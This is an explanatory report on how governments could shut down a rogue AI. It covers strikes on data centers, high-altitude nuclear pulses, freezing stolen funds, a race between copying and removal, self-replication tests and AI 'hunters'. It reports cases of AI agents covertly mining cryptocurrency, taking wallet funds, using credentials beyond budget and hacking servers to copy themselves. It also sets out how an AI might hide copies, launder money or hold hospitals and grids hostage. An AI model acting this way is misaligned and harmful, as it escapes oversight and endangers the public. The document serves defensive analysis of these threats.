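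A state would also have to know when to act. Satellite images can show a new campus, but not how capable the model inside is or how fast it is improving. If the state attacks too early, it starts a crisis over an ordinary product, and if it waits too long, the weights have already been moved elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, listing the monitoring of rival projects and the setting of escalation thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

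The threat of sabotage may also make data centers harder to attack. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began revising its plans for a large AI campus, and The Times of Israel reports that the country is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities. If many countries did the same, a government that later tried to destroy a rogue AI's hardware would have to attack more sites, and those sites would be better protected.

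Even if MAIM works between states, much of it wouldn't apply to a partial seizure. Saboteurs succeed if they delay a training run by a year, and such a run needs thousands of chips in a few places that are easy to find. A rogue AI that already has its weights needs only a server or two to run. Threats against a country's data centers might not deter it, unless it depended on them.

### Armed forces that depend on AI

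Armed forces increasingly use the same kind of cloud data centers that they might have to strike. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs in the public cloud, and AWS hosts the American military's Maven Smart System, according to RUSI. A strike on a cloud data center could therefore damage the attacker's own command systems, which might make commanders hesitate.

A rogue AI might also have got into those systems beforehand. It could then read the plans and move its weights before the bombers arrived, or change a target's coordinates so that the bombers hit the wrong building. It could also redirect or ground weapons that take orders over a network.

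This is a serious problem for an operation that depends on software at every stage, but an operation to destroy one building doesn't have to. Officers can deliver orders on paper, engineers can place explosives by hand, and a pilot can check the building by eye. Interfax-Ukraine notes that some newer drones don't transmit radio control signals at all. That would make them harder for an AI to hijack in flight. Such methods are slower and need more people. They would probably work against the leased cluster, but nobody could use them against thousands of machines in dozens of countries in the same week.

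### Nuclear explosions in space

Vermeer's RAND paper looks for something that could work on that scale, quickly and without other countries' help. One candidate is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground. The first part of the pulse is very fast and can reach 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. It creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, so a piece of metal one centimetre long would get

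50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts,

which could destroy a small electronic component. Longer wires pick up more.

Data centers are partly protected from the pulse because their equipment is indoors. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, leaving about 50 volts across a centimetre. Concrete and masonry would reduce it less, but still noticeably. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against the pulse. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

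The field is also strong over only a small part of the area it reaches. For the field to reach full strength at ground level, the weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse then reaches more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three quarters. A bigger bomb hardly helps, because the field stops getting stronger above a certain explosive power.

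| Area to cover with a strong field | Size | Detonations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The contiguous United States | About 8 million square kilometres | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million square kilometres | About 150 |

The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and nobody knows how long the atmosphere takes to recover. The United States has enough warheads for that many detonations, but Vermeer leaves open whether enough of them have suitable designs and missiles.

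The pulse would probably damage the power grid more than the servers, because the grid has very long wires and a slower part of the pulse could destroy its large transformers. A data center with working generators could keep running without the grid, but hospitals and water pumps without good backup power would stop. People would also lose much of the equipment they need to fight the AI. Vermeer warns that the attack would be counterproductive if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups.

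Other countries might also respond with nuclear weapons. A worldwide HEMP attack would cripple their infrastructure, and unless the United States had convinced them of its purpose beforehand, it would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks such an attack is extremely unlikely to meet all of his conditions: enough damage to the electronics, enough suitable weapons, more harm to the AI than to people, and no nuclear retaliation. He thinks officials who know where the AI is would do better to cut the power to that site or region.

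He is not much more hopeful about the other worldwide options. Shutting down the internet would be incomplete and very damaging. AI programs that multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or that hunt for its copies and delete them, might work better. But these are speculative, and people could lose control of them too. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. He therefore puts more weight on prevention and on governments agreeing on a joint response in advance.

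That conclusion is convincing for the scattered agent, but it applies much less to an AI in one place. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, and set aside conventional strikes because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. Neither choice is a reason not to use these methods on a single building.

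## Can money and accounts taken by an AI be recovered?

Seizing an AI's servers won't stop it if it has the money to rent others the next day. It can also pay technicians, front companies and informants, and so replace much of what people confiscate. Freezing its money doesn't shut the AI down, but it makes the effects of other measures last longer.

Staying alive is cheap for an AI. *Athanor* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, puts the median rental price of the kind of chip it used at $3.49 an hour, a little above the $3 assumed earlier. At that price, the eight chips that hold one copy of a model the size of Kimi K2 cost

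8 × $3.49 × 24 × 365 ≈ $245,000 a year,

or about $20,000 a month. Different sums would rent chips for roughly this long:

| Sum | 8 chips (one copy) | 300 chips (the leased cluster) | 16,000 chips (Meta's 2024 training run) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 15 days | 10 hours | 11 minutes |
| $1 million | 4 years | 40 days | 18 hours |
| $101 million, the Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016 | 410 years | 11 years | 75 days |
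| $2.4 billion, the part of the 2026 Binance theft that no company could freeze | 9,800 years | 260 years | 5 years |

Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for that training run, which would cost about $108 million at this price. So a large bank theft could pay for training a successor, at least by the standards of 2024. But a company renting out 16,000 chips would want a long contract and would vet the customer closely.

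### What AI agents have taken so far

The best-known case involves computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, an AI agent trained by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the team's servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside hacker. When the alerts continued, they compared the times with their training records and found that ROME had started the activity itself. It had diverted chips to mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. No one had prompted it to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

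The team's account doesn't give an amount or identify who would have received the coins. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a side effect of training, not a deliberate choice. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, is less reassured, and points out that AI developers have no legal duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate. The case shows that an agent can try to turn captured chips into money, but it doesn't show that the agent had any plan for the money. Mining on AI chips probably earns far less than the chips cost to rent, so an AI trying to grow would do better selling its work.

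In June 2026 an OpenAI research model took cryptocurrency from somebody's wallet without permission. It was updating a trading app and couldn't get the free tokens it needed to test it, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens it took belonged to a test network and had little real value. The model found the wallet by trying common recovery phrases, the lists of words that unlock a wallet, and considered the ethics before going ahead, according to *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026).

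*RSIGym* (2026) reports an even smaller case. During an experiment, the model Opus 5 found credentials in its workspace that let it use other models outside its budget. It checked its balance before and after each request to confirm that the requests cost it nothing. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents.

These amounts are trivial, so the evidence about recovering large sums has to come from human thieves.

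### Who can freeze what

An AI can't legally own a bank account or shares, so these have to be in the name of a person or a company. That gives investigators somebody to question, whether an accomplice, a dupe or a victim. Cryptocurrency is different, because anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it.

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token tied to the value of a currency, usually the dollar, and the company that issues it can block particular tokens. Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no such issuer. The times below are rough estimates.

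| Form | Who can freeze or reverse it | How fast | What defeats the attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank balance | The bank that holds it, often on a court's order | Hours, if the money is still there | Onward transfers, cash withdrawals, public holidays |
| Stablecoins | The issuer | Minutes to days | Swapping them for bitcoin or ether |
| Bitcoin and ether | A trading exchange, if the coins reach one, or police who obtain the private key | Unpredictable | Avoiding exchanges that cooperate |
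| Cloud credit | The cloud company | Minutes, once it knows which account | Using many accounts, or real customers' accounts |
| Shares | The broker, or a court | Days to weeks | Selling early, or owning them through other companies |
| A company run through people | Courts, and the company's banks | Weeks to years | Layers of ownership, and managers who don't know whom they work for |

Cloud credit is the easiest of these to cancel, because the company that grants it also runs the machines. But cancelling it doesn't recover computing the AI has already used or any weights it copied out before then.

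Banks can also act quickly, but they need a reason to. In the hypothetical attack that Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent collects payments as consulting fees, so each victim's bank would see an ordinary invoice.

Assets held through companies take the longest to recover. In Bangladesh, courts have ordered the freezing or seizure of assets worth about 770 billion taka (roughly $6 billion), including company shares and investment funds, according to Prothom Alo's *Assets worth nearly Tk 770b seized, frozen at home, abroad*. An adviser to the central bank's recovery task force estimated in November 2026 that recovering laundered money could take another five to ten years, according to *Bangladesh Bank shifts to civil lawsuits to recover laundered funds* (2026). He said that recovery gets slower the more layers of transactions the money passes through. He wouldn't say how much was frozen,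 because the owners would then move the rest.

North Korea's remote IT workers are probably the closest human parallel to an AI that earns money through intermediaries. They take jobs at foreign companies under false names and never appear in person. Four Americans and a Ukrainian pleaded guilty to helping them by supplying stolen identities and keeping the employers' laptops in the United States. Coinlive reports that the scheme placed workers at 136 American companies and brought in more than $2.2 million.

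That is about $16,000 per company, slightly less than a month's rent for one copy of the AI. But one copy can do many jobs at once, so an AI with a handful of remote jobs might cover its rent without stealing anything. Freezing stolen funds wouldn't affect that income. Employers would do more to limit it by insisting on meeting new staff in person, although an AI could hire someone to go in its place.

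Courts have been slow to deal with this kind of money. The Justice Department's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against Over $7.74M Laundered* announced a claim to cryptocurrency linked to such workers. American authorities froze or seized the funds in 2022 and 2023 and filed the claim in June 2025. According to fnnews (2026), a judge had awarded them only part of the money by September 2026 because they hadn't identified the other wallets clearly enough.

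### Four thefts by people

| Theft | Stolen | Recovered | Still frozen or under court order | Time since the theft or payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | $101 million | About $34 million | A court order covers $81 million | Ten years |
| Colonial Pipeline ransom, May 2021 | 75 bitcoin, then about $4.4 million | 63.7 bitcoin, by then about $2.3 million | None | One month |
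| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | $48.4 million | $30.5 million | 18 months |
| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | $27.8 million | About $2.8 billion | Five weeks or so |

The Bangladesh thieves used the SWIFT payment system to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 fraudulent instructions to transfer nearly $1 billion from the Bangladeshi central bank's account there. The New York bank blocked 30 of them, which saved far more than anyone has recovered since. Of the money that got through, $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where a misspelled name raised suspicion, and Bangladesh got it back. The other $81 million went to accounts at a Philippine bank that was closed for a public holiday when the request to stop the payments arrived. Much of that money then passed through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law didn't cover at the time.

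Of the recoveries listed in Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, only $68,000 came through the Philippine bank itself. A court in Dhaka has ordered the confiscation of the $81 million, but the order still has to be enforced abroad. In November 2026 the Bangladeshi police missed the deadline for their report on the theft for the hundredth time, according to bdnews24.

Recovery went much better in the Colonial Pipeline case. The company, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, paid a bitcoin ransom to hackers who had locked its computers. The FBI traced the payment through public transaction records, obtained the private key to the wallet that held most of it, and seized those coins within a month. The government recovered 85% of the bitcoin, but the price had fallen, so the coins were worth only about half of the ransom's original dollar value.

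An AI's private keys would have to be stored somewhere, perhaps in the memory of the servers it ran on. That is another reason to copy the memory before cutting the power. If soldiers blew up the only machine that held a key, nobody could ever spend the coins, so the AI would lose them but their owners wouldn't get them back.

The thefts from the cryptocurrency exchanges Bybit and Binance show how much recovery depends on what the thief takes. American authorities blame North Korean hackers for both. Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack* reports that the thieves took about 401,000 ether from Bybit. Bybit (2026) says it had recovered about 3% of the value by August 2026 and that another 2% was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and other firms that hold cryptocurrency.

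The Binance thieves moved most of what they stole in about 20 minutes, but a large part of it was in stablecoins. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that the issuers froze about $2.67 billion of these. A US Secret Service official said its investigators had identified and frozen stolen funds "within minutes of the hack", according to Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. The thieves still had about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether. An AI that planned ahead would steal bitcoin and ether to begin with, or swap its stablecoins for them at once, though swapping billions of dollars' worth would worsen the price it got.

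Returning frozen money takes longer than freezing it because some companies won't release funds without a court order, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) reports that American authorities had court approval to seize or restrain $1.2 billion two weeks after the theft from Binance. Binance then won a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi. Binance got its first $27.8 million back in early December, when a stablecoin issuer moved the frozen tokens without the thieves' consent, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

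Freezing money would be enough to keep it from an AI, so the Binance response looks more effective by that measure than by the 0.4% returned. But an AI's survival depends on how much money it has left, not on the share frozen. If people froze 99.9% of a $6.3 billion theft, the remaining $6.3 million would still rent eight chips for about 25 years. Freezing could do more to stop an AI from paying for thousands of chips.

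The thief also has to convert stolen coins into a form of payment a landlord will accept. Nairametrics' *Binance secures $6.5 billion court order to recover assets stolen in October* (2026) reports that, as part of the Abu Dhabi order, Binance publishes a running list of about 26,000 wallet addresses that hold stolen assets, so that other companies can refuse them. Researchers expect the thieves to need months or even years to launder the rest, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance says 'withdrawal recovery work' complete after $6.3 billion crypto heist* (2026). These hackers have years of practice and government backing. An AI might work faster, but it would have the same few places to cash out, and people could look for its machines while it laundered the money. A small theft would attract much less attention.

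Emergency measures also affect innocent people. Binance stopped all its customers from withdrawing money for two days, and when it allowed withdrawals again, they took out a net $4.7 billion.

### Money the AI has already spent

Suppose an AI steals $1 million and the bank freezes the AI's account a week later. By then the AI has paid $245,000 for a year's rent on eight chips, $300,000 for its own server, $200,000 to contractors who installed the server and its power supply, and $55,000 to an employee of another company for passwords. The bank can freeze only the remaining $200,000.

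The rest of the money is with other people, most of whom gave something in return. A card company can sometimes reverse a purchase weeks later, but a bank transfer is usually final once the recipient has the money, and nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment. The owner of the stolen money could sue the recipients, but in many legal systems someone who honestly accepted the money as payment for real work can keep it.

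Even a full refund wouldn't undo everything the AI had done with the money. The landlord can cancel the lease, and police can seize the server if they find it. But the contractors have finished their work, and the AI may already have used the passwords to get into other systems. The employee who sold the passwords has a strong reason to keep quiet.

Cutting off future pay would make some of the AI's helpers leave. But Carlsmith thinks an AI might also obtain labour in other ways, including persuasion and blackmail, and cutting off pay would have less effect on those helpers.

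Investigators can still use the payments, because each one has a recipient. In this example, they would find the landlord, the server's supplier and the contractors in the bank's records, and the contractors know the address where they installed the server.

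## Can a shutdown succeed if the AI has copies elsewhere?

People can shut down an AI that has copies elsewhere if they keep removing the running copies faster than it makes new ones, even if they don't find them all at once. Finding every stored copy is much harder.

### Running copies and stored copies

A running copy needs chips, electricity and cooling, so people can stop it by taking these away. A stored copy is a file on a disk and needs no power. Someone could probably still read it from an unplugged hard drive after several years.

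A stored copy can't do anything until a person or a program loads it onto suitable chips. If the drive is unplugged, this takes a person, who might be an accomplice or a technician restoring an old backup without knowing what is in it. If the file is on a computer that is switched on, a small program could start loading it on a set date. The program would need hardly any computing power, but it couldn't adapt, so it might fail if the passwords it relied on had changed.

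One reason Gruetzemacher worries about lifting containment too early is that an AI that is resisting may have left dormant copies on scattered devices.

Building models that run only on particular hardware would make stored copies less useful, because a thief would also need the right chips. Barnett and colleagues include this among their measures but rate its readiness as low, a grade they give to ideas without working prototypes.

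If the AI runs on an open-weight model, the weights can't be eradicated, because many people already have copies for ordinary reasons. A shutdown would have to target the particular agents instead, along with their instructions, records and stolen passwords. A fresh download of the model might have the same abilities and bad tendencies, but it wouldn't include the agents' plans.

### A race between copying and removal

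Suppose each running copy makes new copies at an average rate of r per day, and people remove copies at a rate of k per day. If there are N(0) copies at the start, the number after t days is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((r − k) × t).

If the AI can double its numbers every 3 days when nobody interferes, r is ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.231. Suppose people respond with k = 0.3, which gives each copy about a 26% chance of removal each day. Starting from 1,000 copies, the number after 100 days is

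1,000 × e^((0.231 − 0.3) × 100) ≈ 1.

The number halves about every ten days, and ten halvings reduce 1,000 to about one. If k is below 0.231, the number grows instead.

| Removal rate k, per day | Average life of a copy | New copies each one makes in that time | Copies after 100 days, starting from 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 2.3 | 490 million |
| 0.2 | 5 days | 1.2 | 22,000 |
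| 0.231 | 4.3 days | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 days | 0.77 | About 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 days | 0.58 | Almost certainly none |

The number of copies falls if the average copy makes fewer than one new copy before people remove it, just as an epidemic shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person. Near that threshold, small differences in removal speed have large effects. If people take five days on average to remove a copy, the AI ends up with 22,000 copies, but if they take a little over three days, it ends up with about one.

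That last figure is an average. If each copy's fate is independent of the others', there is about an 80% chance that no copies are still running on day 100. If any are, there are about five on average. The chance that none are left reaches 99% on about day 145.

Real investigators also couldn't keep removing the same share of the copies as the number grew. Suppose they can remove 200 a day. About 870 copies would make 200 new ones a day (200 ÷ 0.231 ≈ 870), so the investigators could eventually remove them all if there were fewer than 870 when they started, but would fall further behind if there were more. A delay of a few days could be enough for the number of copies to pass that threshold.

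Most importantly, the equation leaves out the limited supply of capable chips. At eight chips each, the 490 million copies in the table would need almost 4 billion data-center chips, far more than anyone has made. Growth would slow long before the AI reached that many copies, as it ran out of servers it could hack or rent.

Suppose only 5,000 servers are both suitable and poorly protected, and copies search for new ones at random, so they spread more slowly as free servers become scarce. With k = 0.1, the AI would level off at about 2,800 copies. If the owners of half the servers fixed the weakness, the number would fall to about 340. If more than about 57% did, the copies would die out, even if people still took ten days on average to remove each one. Protecting servers can therefore do as much good as hunting for copies, at least if the AI spreads by hacking rather than by renting servers.

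In a real contest, both rates would also change over time. People would probably find the most visible copies first, so k would fall as the better hidden ones remained. The AI could find new ways to spread, and people could get better at recognising it.

### Finding the last copy

Suppose the AI has also hidden 100 stored copies, and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find them all is

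0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. On average they would miss five. To have even a 50% chance of finding all 100, they would need a 99.3% chance of finding each one. If there were only ten hidden copies, a 95% chance for each would be enough to find them all about 60% of the time.

In practice, the chances of finding each copy may not be independent. If the AI hid all 100 in the same way, investigators might find all of them or none, depending on whether they worked out the method.

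Finding 95 of the 100 would still be a good result for containment. If one of the missed copies started up after people had stopped looking, it could grow back to 1,000 in about 30 days. But if people were still removing running copies at k = 0.3, it would lead to only about three more on average before they were all removed. People can therefore tolerate a few hidden copies as long as they keep searching, but they might have to fund the search indefinitely.

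### How well can AI agents copy themselves?

AISI's RepliBench tests measure the separate skills an AI would need to spread, such as obtaining computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a steep rise in success rates on its self-replication tests between 2023 and 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the rates rose from under 5% to over 60%.

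These figures are for separate tasks in simplified settings, and AISI doesn't claim that a model could copy itself from start to finish if it passed them all. If replication took four steps in a row and a model succeeded at each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. According to Transformer, AISI also said that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources.

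*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to METR, which in 2024 described "rogue replication" by agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers told AI agents to break into a test server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs. The Anthropic and OpenAI models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model called Qwen. A small Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of runs.

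In another test, this small model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy broke into the next server and copied itself there, without human help. The three steps together took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The test was much easier than a real attack would be. Each server had a single simple weakness and no defences, and the instructions specified which server to attack. The percentages also leave out runs in which a model refused, which made up 62% of runs for a larger version of Qwen. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable chips that an agent can reach and break into, because few servers on the public internet have such chips. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-center chip, but it has less than 3% as many weights as Kimi K2 and is much less capable than the leading models.

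Making each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If nothing else limited growth, the AI could double its numbers many times a day and no human team could keep up. The three-day doubling time assumed above is therefore a guess about how long a copy needs to find its next server. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the original to 9% and then 6% for later copies, which attacked different servers. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to make one more, which might take less than a day if it had 17 targets.

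An AI that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. In 2025 AISI had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when the models were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a computing cluster.

### What happened to Conficker and Emotet

Malicious software has spread between computers for decades, so past cleanups give some idea of how fast people remove it in practice.

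The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread among Windows computers that lacked security updates. An industry group took over the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for orders, which kept the worm's makers from sending orders through them. That contained Conficker, but more than five million computers were still infected in early 2011. The group said its biggest failure was not cleaning up the infected computers.

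Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover, although the worm's makers had abandoned it. They also found that the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37% in a year. At that rate, going from a million infected machines to one would take about 30 years. Several governments ran national cleanup campaigns, but The Register (2015) quotes the researchers as saying they had found "no evidence" that the leading campaigns made a difference.

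The cleanup of Emotet went much faster. It had infected about 1.6 million computers in the ten months before the police takeover of January 2021, and the police update removed it from most of those still infected. But its makers still had a copy of the program that the police had missed, and they later began installing it on new machines through another criminal network. By March 2022 researchers had counted about 130,000 new infections.

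Removing an AI's copies should be faster than removing Conficker, which was small enough to run unnoticed on almost any PC whose owner didn't care. One copy of a model the size of Kimi K2 fills a server that costs about $300,000, and the server's owner probably employs people to look after it. Governments would also try harder if the AI was dangerous.

Containing an AI could be harder. Both botnets (networks of infected computers) took orders from a limited number of places that people could seize, whereas each copy of an AI could decide what to do without orders. Conficker also stopped changing once its makers gave up on it, but an AI could keep adapting as long as any copy was running.

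### Could AI systems outnumber people?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. His reasoning depends on how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run it. He imagines a human-level model in about 2036 that takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 calculations per second to run. The computing power used in training could then run the model for

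10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. In other words, it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. These copies could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

Karnofsky accepts that people could greatly reduce the AIs' numbers by shutting down the sites with most of the servers. But he expects the AIs to have prepared for this by finding somewhere safe to run. Human allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, or the AIs could make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work.

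Karnofsky's numbers are far beyond current hardware. His imaginary training run is about 26,000 times as large as Meta's 2024 run. The chip-hours of Meta's run would keep about 440 copies of Kimi K2 running for a year. With many agents on each copy, this might amount to tens of thousands of agents, but not hundreds of millions.

In a partial seizure, each side's share of the chips also matters. If a rogue AI has captured 1% of the world's AI chips, then by the same arithmetic people can run 99 times as many copies on the rest. Karnofsky's argument is strongest if the AI systems that people rely on side with the rogue. He assumes that they will coordinate against people in order to show what would happen if they did. They could do so if many of them were copies of the same model and shared its goals. People could use a different model for defence, though it might be weaker.

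The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a more hopeful possibility, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. If people have AI that is on their side, they can copy whatever strategy a rogue AI uses to gain power, so whoever starts with more resources should be able to keep them. This is encouraging if the AI has seized only some resources, but people have constraints that a rogue AI can ignore. They have to keep hospitals open and protect civilians while they fight, and they may want to approve each step their AI takes.

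### Unplugging every server

In a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., players including well-known AI researchers and former government officials unplugged all the servers in every country to shut down a rogue AI, but afterwards judged that they had lost. By one player's account, locking everything down took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably find a way to expand again, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

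This shows what some well-informed people find plausible, but it isn't a test, because the AI was imaginary and could be as clever as the scenario required. RAND has run a comparable exercise four times, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to recommend a response, so the exercise can't show whether that response would have worked.

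It is also unclear how the hidden AI in the Washington exercise would have grown again while people controlled nearly all the capable chips. By the earlier estimate, a large model split across home computers might take 25 minutes to write a page. A smaller model would be faster but easier to outwit. The more work the hidden copies did, the more payments and network traffic they would create for people to notice. But at 25 minutes a page, the large model could still write more than 50 pages a day, which would be plenty for recruiting accomplices by email.

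An AI that stays hidden for long also risks falling behind if people keep improving their own AI in the meantime. A copy of Opus 4 that went into hiding in May 2025 would have faced far more capable models nine months later. The players in Washington, however, had unplugged every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Switching everything off removes the rogue AI's chips, but it also removes some of the best tools for finding any surviving copies.

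### AI tools that hunt or crowd out a rogue AI

People could release AI tools that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" and "hunter/killer AI" against a rogue AI. The vermin would spread from computer to computer, using up the rogue AI's computing power with pointless calculations, and the hunters would delete its copies. In the growth equation, the vermin would lower r and the hunters would raise k.

Both would have to break into computers and keep running there. Vermeer expects that if a rogue AI can do this, people will be able to build tools that can too. It is less certain that the vermin could compete. They would have to modify themselves quickly enough to survive while the rogue AI tried to delete them, and it might already have protected its machines against them. People would ideally build in a kill switch to get rid of the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

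A hunter AI would have to defeat the rogue AI and still obey people, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. A tightly restricted hunter may lose to an opponent with no restrictions, but if people give it the same freedom as the rogue AI, they may lose control of it too.

The hunters' main advantage is that people could give them whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to get its computing power from machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, if an AI's abilities depend mostly on how much computing power it has. In a partial seizure, a gigawatt campus could run at least 1,000 times as many copies as the leased cluster, by the earlier estimates.

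Even with a large data center, the hunters could still damage innocent people's computers. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms used. Welchia created so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including Air Canada's check-in system. The Emotet update was safer because the infected machines were already receiving commands from the servers police had seized, so police didn't have to release a worm of their own.

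Gruetzemacher lists "countermeasure AI deployment" in Class 0, his least disruptive class of measures. That seems right for a tool that searches a company's own network with the company's permission. Digital vermin loose on the internet would be much more disruptive, because they could slow down a hospital's computers as easily as the ones running the rogue AI.

Hunter and vermin programs need a network to spread, so an internet shutdown would hinder them. Vermeer suggests using these programs first and then shutting down the internet to limit whatever survives of the AI. But no program can delete a file from a drive that isn't connected to anything, so people would still have to find those drives.

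## Could an AI deter a shutdown by holding essential services hostage?

An AI could deter a shutdown by holding an essential service hostage, but it may not need to threaten anyone. If a hospital can't work without the AI, its managers already have a reason to keep the AI running.

Three obstacles to a shutdown are easy to confuse. Dependence means that switching off the AI would also stop a service it provides. A threat is a promise by the AI to do harm if people attack it. Collateral damage is the harm that people's countermeasures do to bystanders, who may never have used the AI.

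| Service | Dependence | Threat | Collateral damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | The AI reads the scans, and too few radiologists remain to do it | An AI with access to the drug pumps threatens to change the doses | An internet shutdown aimed at an AI elsewhere cuts doctors off from patients' records |
| Grid operator | The AI matches supply to demand from minute to minute | The AI threatens to open the breakers and black out a city | Officials black out a district to stop one data center |
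| Payment system | The AI approves card payments | The AI threatens to scramble account balances | Closing a cloud data center stops card payments at unrelated banks |

Dependence on an AI, threats from it, and collateral damage from shutting it down need different remedies. A hospital can reduce its dependence with a fallback, such as a weaker but trusted system or a manual procedure, that takes over while the AI is off. A fallback wouldn't help against an AI that threatens to black out the city. Engineers would have to lock it out of the breakers. To reduce collateral damage, people need a more precise measure, such as unplugging one rack instead of disconnecting a region.

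The water company could face all three obstacles at once. Its pumps depend on the AI, the AI could threaten to put too much chlorine in the water, and cutting power to the building might stop the pumps along with the servers.

### What outages have done

Accidental outages give some idea of what a shutdown would cost, since patients and shoppers lose the same services either way.

The best measurements for hospitals come from 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to check 2,232 American hospitals and found disruption at 759 (34%). They identified 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring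 fetuses. In 52 hospital organisations, connections to patient records failed for a median of 5.1 hours. Some other services were down for more than two days, partly because technicians had to repair each computer in person.

Tully and colleagues measured the disruption from outside the hospitals, so they couldn't see how well staff coped, and they didn't count deaths. Their study is good evidence that one fault can interrupt care at hundreds of hospitals, but officials can't use it to estimate how many patients a shutdown would kill.

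Hospitals often cope with outages by sending patients elsewhere. One hospital did this and postponed non-urgent care during an outage in November 2026 (Topping, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*). Sending patients elsewhere works only if neighbouring hospitals are still running, so a regional shutdown would probably do more harm per hospital than a local one.

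The clearest case for payments is the failure of a Google data center in London on 20 October 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that an underground cable fault cut the center's main power supply, causing problems that lasted about six hours and affected banks, courts and hospitals. *The Outage Flu of 2026* (CityNews, 2026) reports that customers of the financial company Revolut had trouble with card payments and transfers across Europe. Gruetzemacher puts measures that disrupt a single facility in his mildest class, but the London failure suggests that switching off some single buildings would cause serious disruption.

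Four weeks later, a fault at JPMorgan Chase kept customers of several other American banks out of their accounts and disrupted the money-transfer service Zelle, according to CityNews' *Apple joins a parade of technology hiccups in recent days* (2026). Chase was back to normal the next day.

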